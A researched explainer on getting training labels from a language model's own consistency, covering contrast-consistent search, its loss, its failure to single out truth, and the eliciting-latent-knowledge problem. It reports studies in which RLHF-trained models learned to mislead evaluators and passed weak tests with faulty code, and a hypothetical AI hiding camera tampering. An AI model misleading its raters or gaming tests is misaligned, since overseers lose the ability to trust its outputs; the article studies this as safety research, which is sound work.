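# Getting training labels from a language model's own consistency judgments

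## What are training labels without human supervision, and why are they wanted?

A training label is an answer attached to an example so that a machine-learning model can learn from it. People have usually supplied these answers. Since 2022, researchers have also tried to get them from a language model, by searching for the set of answers that fits together best according to that model. The two main methods are contrast-consistent search (2022) and internal coherence maximization (2025), and neither uses examples with known answers.

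One labeling task is deciding whether a proposed solution to a school math problem is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released 8,500 such problems as a dataset called GSM8K. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person eats. A solution that divides 96 cookies by 16 and gets 6 is labeled True, while one that mistakenly uses one dozen per batch and gets 3 is labeled False.

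A labelling assigns one label to every example in a dataset. The labels don't have to be correct, so marking every solution True is also a labelling. A set of *n* solutions, each marked True or False, has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible labellings, and the difficulty is picking a good one without an answer key.

### How labels train a model

The starting point is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, with no later training to act as an assistant. Suppose its input consists of Beth's problem, a proposed solution and the unfinished sentence "I think this Claim is". The base model gives probabilities to "True" and "False" as the next word, and the more probable one counts as its answer. This is zero-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the input also contains labelled examples, sometimes many, which show the model what the task is. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*,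 Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fitted 160 labelled examples into a single prompt for one dataset.

Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, while fine-tuning adjusts them through further training on labelled examples, so that the model gives the supplied labels a higher probability. For the largest models, the choice between the two may matter less than expected. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that prompts with five correctly labelled examples were competitive with fine-tuning on many language tasks.

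Labels can also be used to train a second model that scores the first model's outputs. Cobbe's team sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, labelled each one by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a "verifier" to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Given a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score. This helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger.

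A reward model works in a similar way, but its scores are used to train another model. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and an assistant is then trained to give responses that score well. If the annotators consistently make the same error, the assistant can therefore learn it.

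### Why human labels can fail

Annotators disagree even on short and simple material. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, asked crowdworkers which of two responses to an instruction they preferred. They used a qualification test to select 16 workers from 34 candidates. Even so, an individual worker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The workers also tended to prefer longer responses. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects differences in taste, but a model trained on these labels can't distinguish taste from carelessness.

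*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for doing without human labels. A model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors and, more troublingly, a model rewarded for high ratings may learn to produce errors that raters cannot detect.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the second half of that argument in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. The training barely improved correctness, but people approved of the outputs more often. On the question-answering task, with a reward model trained for that task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. On the programming task, where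 the reward was passing the two simplest tests, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators had written.

The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even then, and the evaluators had only three minutes per question or ten per program, so the exact figures would not carry over to other conditions. But the effect appeared even though nobody had designed the rewards to encourage deception.

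Some tasks may also be beyond what annotators can judge at all. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no person could reliably check for safety. Wen, Ankner and colleagues measured a milder case. They showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, and on only 53.8% of the pairs meant to serve as training examples. A model from Llama, Meta's family of openly released language models, reached about 80% after training on the true answers. The annotators' labels would have been a poor guide for a model that could learn to do the task better than they could.

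### What the model must already represent

Labelling without human supervision rests on the assumption that a base model already represents the concept in question and only needs to be made to apply it. Getting the model to do this without giving it any correct labels is called unsupervised elicitation. Burns and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model that can write complicated code should also have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. People still need to write the task description, as the blog post *Unsupervised Elicitation* by Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledges.

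Some indirect evidence supports the assumption. In the 2025 experiments by Wen and colleagues, Llama base models with zero-shot prompting were about 60% accurate on a test of truthfulness and 48% accurate at judging mathematics solutions, close to guessing. Fine-tuning on 2,560 correctly labelled examples raised these figures to 92% and 78%. A base model has already processed far more text than this, so the labels probably did more to indicate the task than to teach it, though the comparison doesn't rule out some teaching.

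The assumption can fail in three ways, which call for different responses.

- **The concept is absent.** When asked for 1241 × 123, the early language model GPT-3 answered 14812; the correct product is 152,643. If a model has not learned to multiply, a search through its own judgments has nothing to find.
- **The concept is present but weak.** The 2023 study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a label from a model's internal activations. With correct labels the probes averaged 72% on a group of language tasks, against 82% for fine-tuning the whole model. The activations carried the relevant information, but not in a form that a simple classifier could fully recover.
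- **The concept is present but another feature is more salient.** Salience is how readily a model uses a given feature to sort examples when nothing tells it which feature to use.

Wen and colleagues illustrated salience with a case designed to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, defined that poem as the better one, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. Internal coherence maximization did no better than chance, because although a large language model can detect the word "sun", nothing connected that word with quality.

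A competing feature can do more damage than this, because it can produce consistent labels for the wrong thing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used statements from a political fact-checking site. Even when they prompted for factual correctness, most methods produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than correctness. Salience is still loosely defined. The 2023 study listed a good definition of it among the open problems, and researchers often infer that a feature was salient from the fact that a method found it.

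### Reading activations or reading outputs

Methods also differ in the data they use to find the concept. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. Internal coherence maximization uses output probabilities, such as the probability of "True" as the next word. Canavan and colleagues compute a score from such probabilities by subtracting the log probability of the negative answer from that of the positive one.

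One reason to get labels from activations is that a model's outputs can be false for reasons unrelated to what it represents. A base model continues text in the same manner as the prompt, so a prompt full of wrong answers may lead to another wrong answer, even though the activations might still contain the information needed for the right one. But a probe requires access to the model's internals and a choice of which layer to read. Methods that use outputs require neither and let examples in the prompt influence one another's labels, though anything that distorts the outputs also distorts the labels.

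### Three recurring datasets

Much of the evidence on internal coherence maximization comes from three datasets, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues turned into claims to be labelled True or False.

| Dataset | Example | Source of the golden labels | Training / test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Question: what happens if you smash a mirror? Claim: you will have seven years of bad luck. (False) | Reference answers by the benchmark's creators | 2,560 / 1,000 |
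| GSM8K-verification | Problem: Beth's cookies. Claim: a worked solution that ends in 3. (False) | The final answer, plus a check of the steps by another language model | 2,560 / 2,971 |
| Alpaca | Request: design a medium-level sudoku. Claim: response A, which announces an attached puzzle, is more helpful and harmless than response B, which describes a sudoku grid. | For the test set, a majority vote of four annotators | 2,048 / 933 |

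Of the three datasets, *TruthfulQA* is the hardest test of the idea that consistency leads to truth. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions to elicit popular misconceptions, and discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. A model trained to predict human text can be expected to reproduce common superstitions. In their tests, the largest models were generally the least truthful.

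GSM8K-verification has a clearer standard, since arithmetic is right or wrong. Alpaca's standard is the vaguest. In the sudoku example, neither response supplies a puzzle, so an annotator has to decide which failure is worse.

### Golden labels and human labels

Golden labels are the reference answers that come with a benchmark, and researchers treat them as correct when measuring accuracy. Human labels come from paid annotators or survey respondents, who may be wrong or disagree. A method that matches training on golden labels does as well as if the benchmark's answer key had been available, whereas a method that beats training on human labels may do so only because the annotators were unreliable.

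The distinction is least clear for Alpaca, where both kinds of label come from people. Each training label is one annotator's choice, while each test label is the majority choice of four annotators. A method that beats the human labels on Alpaca therefore predicts the majority's preference better than a model trained on individual choices does. This result is useful, but it does not show that the method exceeds human judgment in general.

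Golden labels contain mistakes too. When Lin and colleagues gave an outside validator 100 TruthfulQA questions, each with one true and one false answer, the validator disagreed with the labels on 7%, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of the errors were the validator's. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems had serious flaws. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) later reported a higher share of faulty questions, 5%, in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, although the 27 they counted are 9% of their 300-question sample. They had given the sample to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. One faulty question starts with ten stalls of cows but later divides new cows among "the twenty stalls".

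GSM8K-verification has an additional source of error, because its labels depend partly on another model's judgment. A solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Wen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the intermediate steps with the reference solution. Differences of a percentage point or two between methods on these datasets deserve little weight.

### Testing on tasks with known answers

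Researchers want these methods for tasks that have no answer key, but they test them on tasks that have one because they need golden labels to measure accuracy. They usually hide the labels while the method runs, then use them to grade the result.

Hiding the labels this way does not remove their influence entirely. Burns and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had checked their results against the correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they set aside their largest model and about half of their language tasks. They also pointed out that answers to familiar benchmark tasks may be unusually easy to elicit, because a base model's training text probably included similar questions with human answers. Knowledge that no one has written down might be harder to elicit.

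Canavan and colleagues point out that, once testing is over, there may be no correct labels to compare the method's labels with. If someone uses the method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice, and its labels are wrong, the failure may stay hidden until it causes serious harm.

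## How does contrast-consistent search find labels in a model's activations?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, labels yes-or-no questions using the fact that if one answer is right, the other is wrong. It trains a probe to find a direction in the model's activations, meaning a weighted combination of them, along which the two answers to each question come out as opposites. Training does not change the model.

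### From a question to a pair of activations

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with a list of questions that each have two possible answers. For every question, it builds a contrast pair by writing out the question with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Other answers work too, such as "positive" and "negative" for a movie review, provided exactly one is right.

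The model then processes both texts. Each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, each list has 4,096 numbers. CCS keeps the list for the last token, because by then the model has processed the question and the proposed answer together. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer, although middle layers worked better for two of their models.

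A probe trained on these raw activations could learn to detect whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No" instead of whether it is true. Suppose that, along some direction, a final "Yes" adds 10 to a text's score and a final "No" adds nothing, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. True and false "Yes" texts then score 11 and 9, and true and false "No" texts score 1 and −1. A probe that called every text scoring above 5 true would be confident and perfectly consistent, but it would answer "yes" to every question.

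CCS therefore subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" activations. In the example, if half the texts in each group are true, the averages are 10 and 0, which leaves 1 for every true text and −1 for every false one. Real activations are less regular, so this step reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee that truth is the main difference left.

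### The probe and its loss

The probe multiplies each normalized activation *x* by a vector of weights *θ*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

*p*(*x*) = *σ*(*θ* · *x* + *b*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Write *p*(yes) and *p*(no) for the probabilities that the probe gives to the two texts in a pair. The loss for that pair is

*L* = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

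Training adjusts *θ* and *b* to minimize the average loss over all pairs. The part in square brackets is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The part with the minimum is the confidence term, which is zero only when the probe gives at least one answer a probability of zero.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything has a consistency term of 0 but a confidence term of 0.5² = 0.25. Without the confidence term, this probe would have the lowest possible loss. The confidence term would not work alone either, since a probe could minimize it by giving both answers a probability of zero.

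The result depends somewhat on the probe's random initial weights. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

To label a question, CCS averages *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no), and answers "yes" if the average is above 0.5. In the example, the average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85. This always picks the answer with the higher probability. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) shows that the label depends only on whether *θ* · (*x*<sub>yes</sub> − *x*<sub>no</sub>) is positive, because *b* is the same for both texts and *σ* always rises with its input. CCS therefore classifies questions by the difference within each pair, and there may be no boundary that separates all the true texts from all the false ones.

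Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-no questions about short passages, they trained one probe on the part of a model that processes the input and another on the part that generates the answer. The input-side probe gave more confident outputs but was right only 52% of the time, while the answer-side probe was right 98% of the time.

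The loss also has a smaller flaw in that it favors low probabilities for no good reason. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 have a loss of 0.02, while their mirror image, 0.9 and 0.2, has a loss of 0.05. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by also including 1 − *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no) in the minimum, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.02.

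### Which end of the direction means True?

If the probe gives 0.2 to "yes" and 0.9 to "no", the loss is still 0.05, but the label changes. A probe that answers every question wrongly can have as low a loss as one that answers every question correctly, so CCS only sorts questions into two groups, and something else has to determine which group is "yes".

Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy on the test set both ways and reported the higher figure. This uses the test labels, though only to make a single choice. For a probe that guessed at random on 400 test questions, the choice would raise the expected accuracy only from 50% to about 52%. But a random direction in a model's activations is often related to the truth, and the choice turns a probe that is right 25% of the time into one that is right 75% of the time. According to the blog post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did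 Not Find*, untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets, which makes 50% a misleading baseline for CCS. In a reply, one of the method's inventors pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors.

In principle, logic can identify which group is True and which is False without labels. If CCS places two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement is the False group. Burns and colleagues described this solution in an appendix, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used it in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised. The solution relies on the model representing "and" correctly and on the probe handling joined statements.

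Later experiments have often still used labels. Canavan and colleagues used them to choose the direction with the higher AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. They also used labels to choose the layer, picking the one where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K problems. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in model outputs, includes a version of CCS that uses training labels only to choose the score's direction.

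A few labeled examples are usually enough to determine the probe's sign. If a probe is right 70% of the time, a majority vote over nine trusted examples will identify the correct sign about 90% of the time. Choosing a layer by accuracy departs further from the unsupervised ideal, because there are many layers to choose from.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and several kinds of question answering. They took 1,000 examples from most datasets, trained on 60% of them without labels and tested on the rest, using about nine differently worded prompts per dataset. They also balanced the correct answers in every dataset. The post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* objects that CCS may depend on this balance, which nobody can check without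 labels.

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with zero-shot prompting. Models often favor one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers shifted the threshold until each answer came up half the time. This calibration raised zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, making it a fairly strong baseline.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | First principal component (%) | Probe trained with labels (%) |
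|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat zero-shot prompting by four points on average, but without T5 the gain would be just under two points. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for zero-shot prompting. The probe trained with labels did much better than either method, so the activations contained much information that CCS did not find.

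A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. This suggests that CCS was not just learning the quirks of each dataset.

GPT-J was the only model in the table trained purely to predict the next word, and it had the lowest CCS accuracy. The choice of layer may partly explain this. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes a test that added a remark such as "That's right!" after the proposed answer. Accuracy fell sharply at GPT-J's last layer but less so eight layers earlier. This may be because the last layer mainly carries information for predicting the next word, which after such a remark has little to do with whether the answer was correct.

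Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by beginning each prompt with a series of absurd answers, including the claim that telescopes work using beams emitted from the eye. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Results like this motivate reading labels from activations, since those labels can stay accurate when a model's outputs get worse.

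However, the evidence for this resistance comes mainly from UnifiedQA, because the prefix had little effect on most of the other models. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, which suggests that the odd format, rather than the falsehoods, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. CCS also resisted the prefix only when it used UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. When it used the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

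### Using the first principal component instead

Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method without a consistency loss. It subtracts the normalized "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the first principal component. Each question gets one of two labels depending on which side of zero its difference falls along this direction. The method has the same sign ambiguity as CCS, but it doesn't need repeated training from random starting points.

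The normalization example shows why this can work. After the averages are removed, true texts score 1 and false texts score −1, so the difference within a pair is 2 when "yes" is right and −2 when "no" is right. If nothing else varies as much, these differences vary most along the direction that represents truth.

This method averaged 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS, and it did better than CCS on RoBERTa. The contrast pairs and normalization, which both methods use, therefore seem to account for most of the accuracy, and the CCS loss adds little.

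It doesn't follow that consistency is irrelevant. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS in 2023, pointed out that the principal-component method rewards consistency indirectly. Let *A* and *B* be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. The variance of their difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

This quantity is large when the scores are spread widely, which resembles confidence, and when a high score for one answer goes with a low score for the other, which resembles consistency. The simpler method therefore searches for much the same properties as CCS, but in a different way.

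### Other loss functions

Fry and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the direction. Their loss rewards a large gap between the two texts in a pair and penalizes variation in the midpoint between them, and a parameter sets the balance between the two terms. Its accuracy averaged 75.6% over five datasets, compared with 73.1% for the first principal component and 71.1% for CCS. Random directions reached 63.9%, and probes trained with labels reached 86.7%. The lead over CCS is hard to interpret because they used labels to set the parameter. When they set it to imitate CCS instead, accuracy was 71.8%.

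EleutherAI's method added a requirement that paraphrases of a statement get similar scores, and it could optionally use some labels. The group tested it on models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. They trained the probes on easier questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could recover the right answers to harder questions with "Bob". Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for the principal-component method and 0.5 for guessing. Giving weight to negation consistency made the results worse. EleutherAI called the experimental side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

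*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tests the CCS loss more directly by removing one of its terms, using Llama-2-7b and five datasets where CCS worked well. Average accuracy on the five datasets ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence term and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. The consistency term alone still did poorly even after Schouten and Bloem changed the training to block the trivial solution in which every probability is 0.5. The confidence term must therefore do more than prevent that solution, which was its original purpose.

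According to Schouten and Bloem, confident outputs require large scores, which pushes the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with almost no variation, every text has a score near zero and a probability near 0.5, so the two answers are consistent but carry no information. A useful direction is therefore one where the sum of a pair's two scores is small relative to the size of the scores. Schouten and Bloem turned this condition into an equation with an exact solution, which removes the dependence on random starting weights. The solution's accuracy matched that of CCS where CCS was stable, and otherwise generally fell between the best and worst CCS runs.

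Their experiments also include cases where the principal-component method fails but CCS works. When they read activations from the period after the answer, rather than from the answer itself, the first principal component was right on 51% of statements about the locations of cities, and CCS on 98%. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 53% and 93%. The second principal component reached 97% on the city statements and 92% on the reviews, so the information was present but some other feature varied more. Looking for large variation alone is therefore not always enough to find the labels, though this isn't visible from the similar averages in the original study.

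A probe's loss is not a reliable sign of its accuracy. A probe that always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.2, and *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on new questions while still labelling them accurately. It also reports at least 20 mutually perpendicular directions with similar accuracy, so CCS does not identify a unique "truth direction". Farquhar and colleagues proved that probes for features unrelated to truth can have zero loss.

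### Results on newer models

Schouten and Bloem's CCS probes ranged from near-perfect to near-chance accuracy on Llama-2-7b. The probes read the answer token's activations at layer 16 and averaged 100% on comparisons between numbers and 99% on the locations of cities, but only 54% on RTE, which tests whether one text implies another. On SNLI, another test of implication, they averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points across 30 random starts. The strong results on simple facts show that CCS can work on a model trained to predict the next word, but they are little evidence of how well it works on harder judgments.

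Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to a different contrast, between harmful and safe statements, in 16 models. They added both "Yes" and "No" to each statement and checked whether the probe's four outputs were consistent. For instance, agreeing with a safe statement should go with rejecting its harmful negation. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores fell for the models that had separated harmful and safe statements well, as expected if their probes had been responding to the negation. But harmful and safe statements can differ in tone, so a probe that separates them may not be tracking what the model represents as true.

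Schouten and Bloem traced one such confusion on COPA, a dataset where the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS averaged 59% on it. Their exact method produces a ranked list of directions, and on COPA two stood out instead of one. They inspected the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the top direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, such as guests being gracious or going hungry after a host serves dinner. The second direction was 70% accurate at identifying the correct event.

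## Why can a perfectly consistent labelling be the wrong one?

The CCS loss is low when a probe gives opposite, confident answers to the two texts in a contrast pair. A probe that tracks truth does this, but a probe that tracks something else can do it too. This is an identification problem, meaning several solutions fit equally well and the loss does not determine which one is intended.

### Any feature can have zero loss

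Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Write *h*(*q*) = 1 if question *q* has the feature and *h*(*q*) = 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by

*p*(yes) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*(*q*)

Its loss is

*L* = [*h*(*q*) − (1 − (1 − *h*(*q*)))]² + min{*h*(*q*), 1 − *h*(*q*)}² = 0

The bracket is *h*(*q*) − *h*(*q*), which is zero, and one of the two numbers in the minimum is always zero, so the loss is zero and no probe can have a lower one. The probe's final answer, the average of *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no), is *h*(*q*), so it answers "yes" to exactly those questions with an even number of letters.

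This is the first of two theorems by Farquhar and colleagues. The second extends the result to imperfect probes, using the corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Given any probe and any labelling of the questions, we can replace *p*(yes) with 1 − *p*(yes) and *p*(no) with 1 − *p*(no) wherever the probe's answer differs from the labelling. The new probe reproduces the chosen labelling and has the same loss as the old one. For instance, if *p*(yes) is 0.9 and *p*(no) is 0.2, they become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no" without changing the loss.

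Both theorems allow the probe to be any function of the text. A real CCS probe is more limited, because it applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of activations, so it never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The theorems don't show that such a probe could represent any given feature, or that training would find it.

Requiring the probe to be linear rules out few labellings of the training questions. GPT-J has 4,096 numbers per activation, while 600 training questions give 1,200 texts. With more weights than texts, there will generally be a linear probe with almost zero loss for any division of the questions into two groups. But a probe fitted to an arbitrary division would usually fail on new questions, whereas CCS probes often work on other datasets. The main alternatives to truth are therefore other features that the model represents.

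### What the probes found instead of truth

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether such features can be found instead of the right answer. They used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, T5, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. For each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starts. They also tried the first principal component and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

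In one experiment, the task was to judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%. The principal-component and k-means methods mostly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead, and many of the CCS probes separated them perfectly.

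It is surprising that the added word had any effect, since both texts in a contrast pair end with the same one. A probe that detected only "Shed" would give both texts the same output, which is inconsistent. To get a low loss, the probe must respond to a combination of the added word and the proposed answer:

| End of the text | Probe's output |
|---|---|
| positive. Shed | 1 |
| negative. Shed | 0 |
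| positive. Banana | 0 |
| negative. Banana | 1 |

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models can represent such combinations along separate directions. Ordinary normalization does not remove them, because it subtracts the average over all the "positive" texts. Half of those texts end in one word and half in the other, so the effects of the combination cancel out in the average. Excluding all combinations would not help either, because the right answer is also a combination of the label and the review's sentiment, with "positive" being true for a favorable review and false for an unfavorable one.

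Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction than adding "Banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated her opinion, which was positive for a random half of the reviews and negative for the rest. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the sentiment of the reviews poorly. Stating her opinion once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the original T5, but the instruction-trained T5 required several repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer, rather than finding a representation of her beliefs.

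A third experiment avoided this ambiguity by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being tested. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the examples in the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did fairly well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods remained accurate.

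Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three smaller models. None of their CCS probes on Mistral-7B tracked Alice's opinion, although the model's own zero-shot accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39%. They suspect that the smaller models did not represent Alice's opinion clearly enough for a probe to detect it. In this case, reading activations protected the labels from a misleading prompt.

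Even without a planted distraction, the wording of the prompt can change the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried adding an instruction to TruthfulQA prompts to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths, with and without attributing the answers to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, accuracy was higher with either version than with the plain prompt. Laurito and colleagues found too much variation on TruthfulQA to draw a conclusion, but they saw a similar effect on CommonClaim, another dataset of true and false statements:

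| Method, on Mistral-7B | Plain prompt (%) | Literal instruction (%) | Professor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| First principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Probe trained with labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The probe trained with labels did equally well with all three prompts, so the information was available each time. The wording affected how easily the unsupervised methods found it. Someone without an answer key could not directly tell which prompt had worked best.

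### Human belief as a competitor to truth

Random words are easy to recognize as distractions, but a feature that tracks what people believe would be much harder to tell apart from truth, because the two agree on every question that people answer correctly.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief is going to steal the diamond and make the camera show a fake picture, the system must somehow represent the tampering to predict that picture correctly. The aim is to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the system represents, such as whether the diamond is still there.

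Christiano and colleagues compare two possible reporters. A "direct translator" converts the system's representation of events into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If the training labels come only from cases that people judge correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. When the camera shows a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Any mistakes in the human labels give the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator, because it reproduces them.

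CCS removes this last advantage by not using human labels, but it doesn't favour truth. Let *t*(*q*) be the true answer to a question and *b*(*q*) the answer that people believe. By the first theorem, there is a zero-loss probe for each. The two probes differ only on questions where people are wrong, so we can't distinguish them by testing on questions with reliable answers, or by using a few trusted labels to settle which end of the direction means True.

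Representing human beliefs also helps a base model predict text, since people wrote most of the text it learned from. Collin Burns, one of the inventors of CCS, acknowledged in 2022 that models at the time might represent only something like human opinion about what is true. He expected more capable models to represent the truth itself as well, because recognizing that a writer is reliable helps to predict what that writer will say next. Farquhar and colleagues add that representing the beliefs of many groups, including political movements, cultures and people with particular superstitions, would help a model predict internet text.

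There is little direct evidence that CCS finds what people believe instead of what is true on ordinary data. The experiments with Alice come closest. The same team also tried statements that linked political positions with mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, so the team could not tell what the probes had detected.

There is also some evidence that truth can have a separate representation. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Probes fitted to middle layers in truthful contexts generalized well to the untruthful ones, whether or not they were trained with labels. The models evidently kept information about the right answer even when trained to output something else. But people knew the right answers to these questions, so the experiment doesn't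 show whether models represent truth separately from human belief.

### Searching a short list of candidates

Burns argued that the problem might be manageable if only a few features are as consistent as truth, because researchers could find them all and then choose among them. He imagined that one to three yes-or-no choices might be enough to identify the right one, and thought that even ten, which would distinguish 1,024 candidates, would not change the task much.

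The 20 perpendicular directions in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* suggest that the list could be long. They came from running CCS repeatedly, each time excluding the directions already found. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these directions often worked too, and there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, ways to choose which of the 20 to include.

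However, even a million directions may produce similar labellings. Burns replied that if the 20 directions sort questions into roughly the same groups, they are equivalent for his purposes. In the post, removing just one direction, the difference between the average true and average false activations, also reduced the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels to about 50%. This suggests that the many directions may have carried overlapping information about a single property.

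The important number is how many different labellings the model's features can produce, and it could still be large. Suppose a model represents the answers to questions about medicine, law and history along three separate directions. A probe could reverse the answers in any of these subjects and remain consistent, which gives 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 labellings. Twenty such subjects would give more than a million. We need experiments to find out whether models store facts separately enough for this to happen, and high accuracy on familiar datasets doesn't settle the question.

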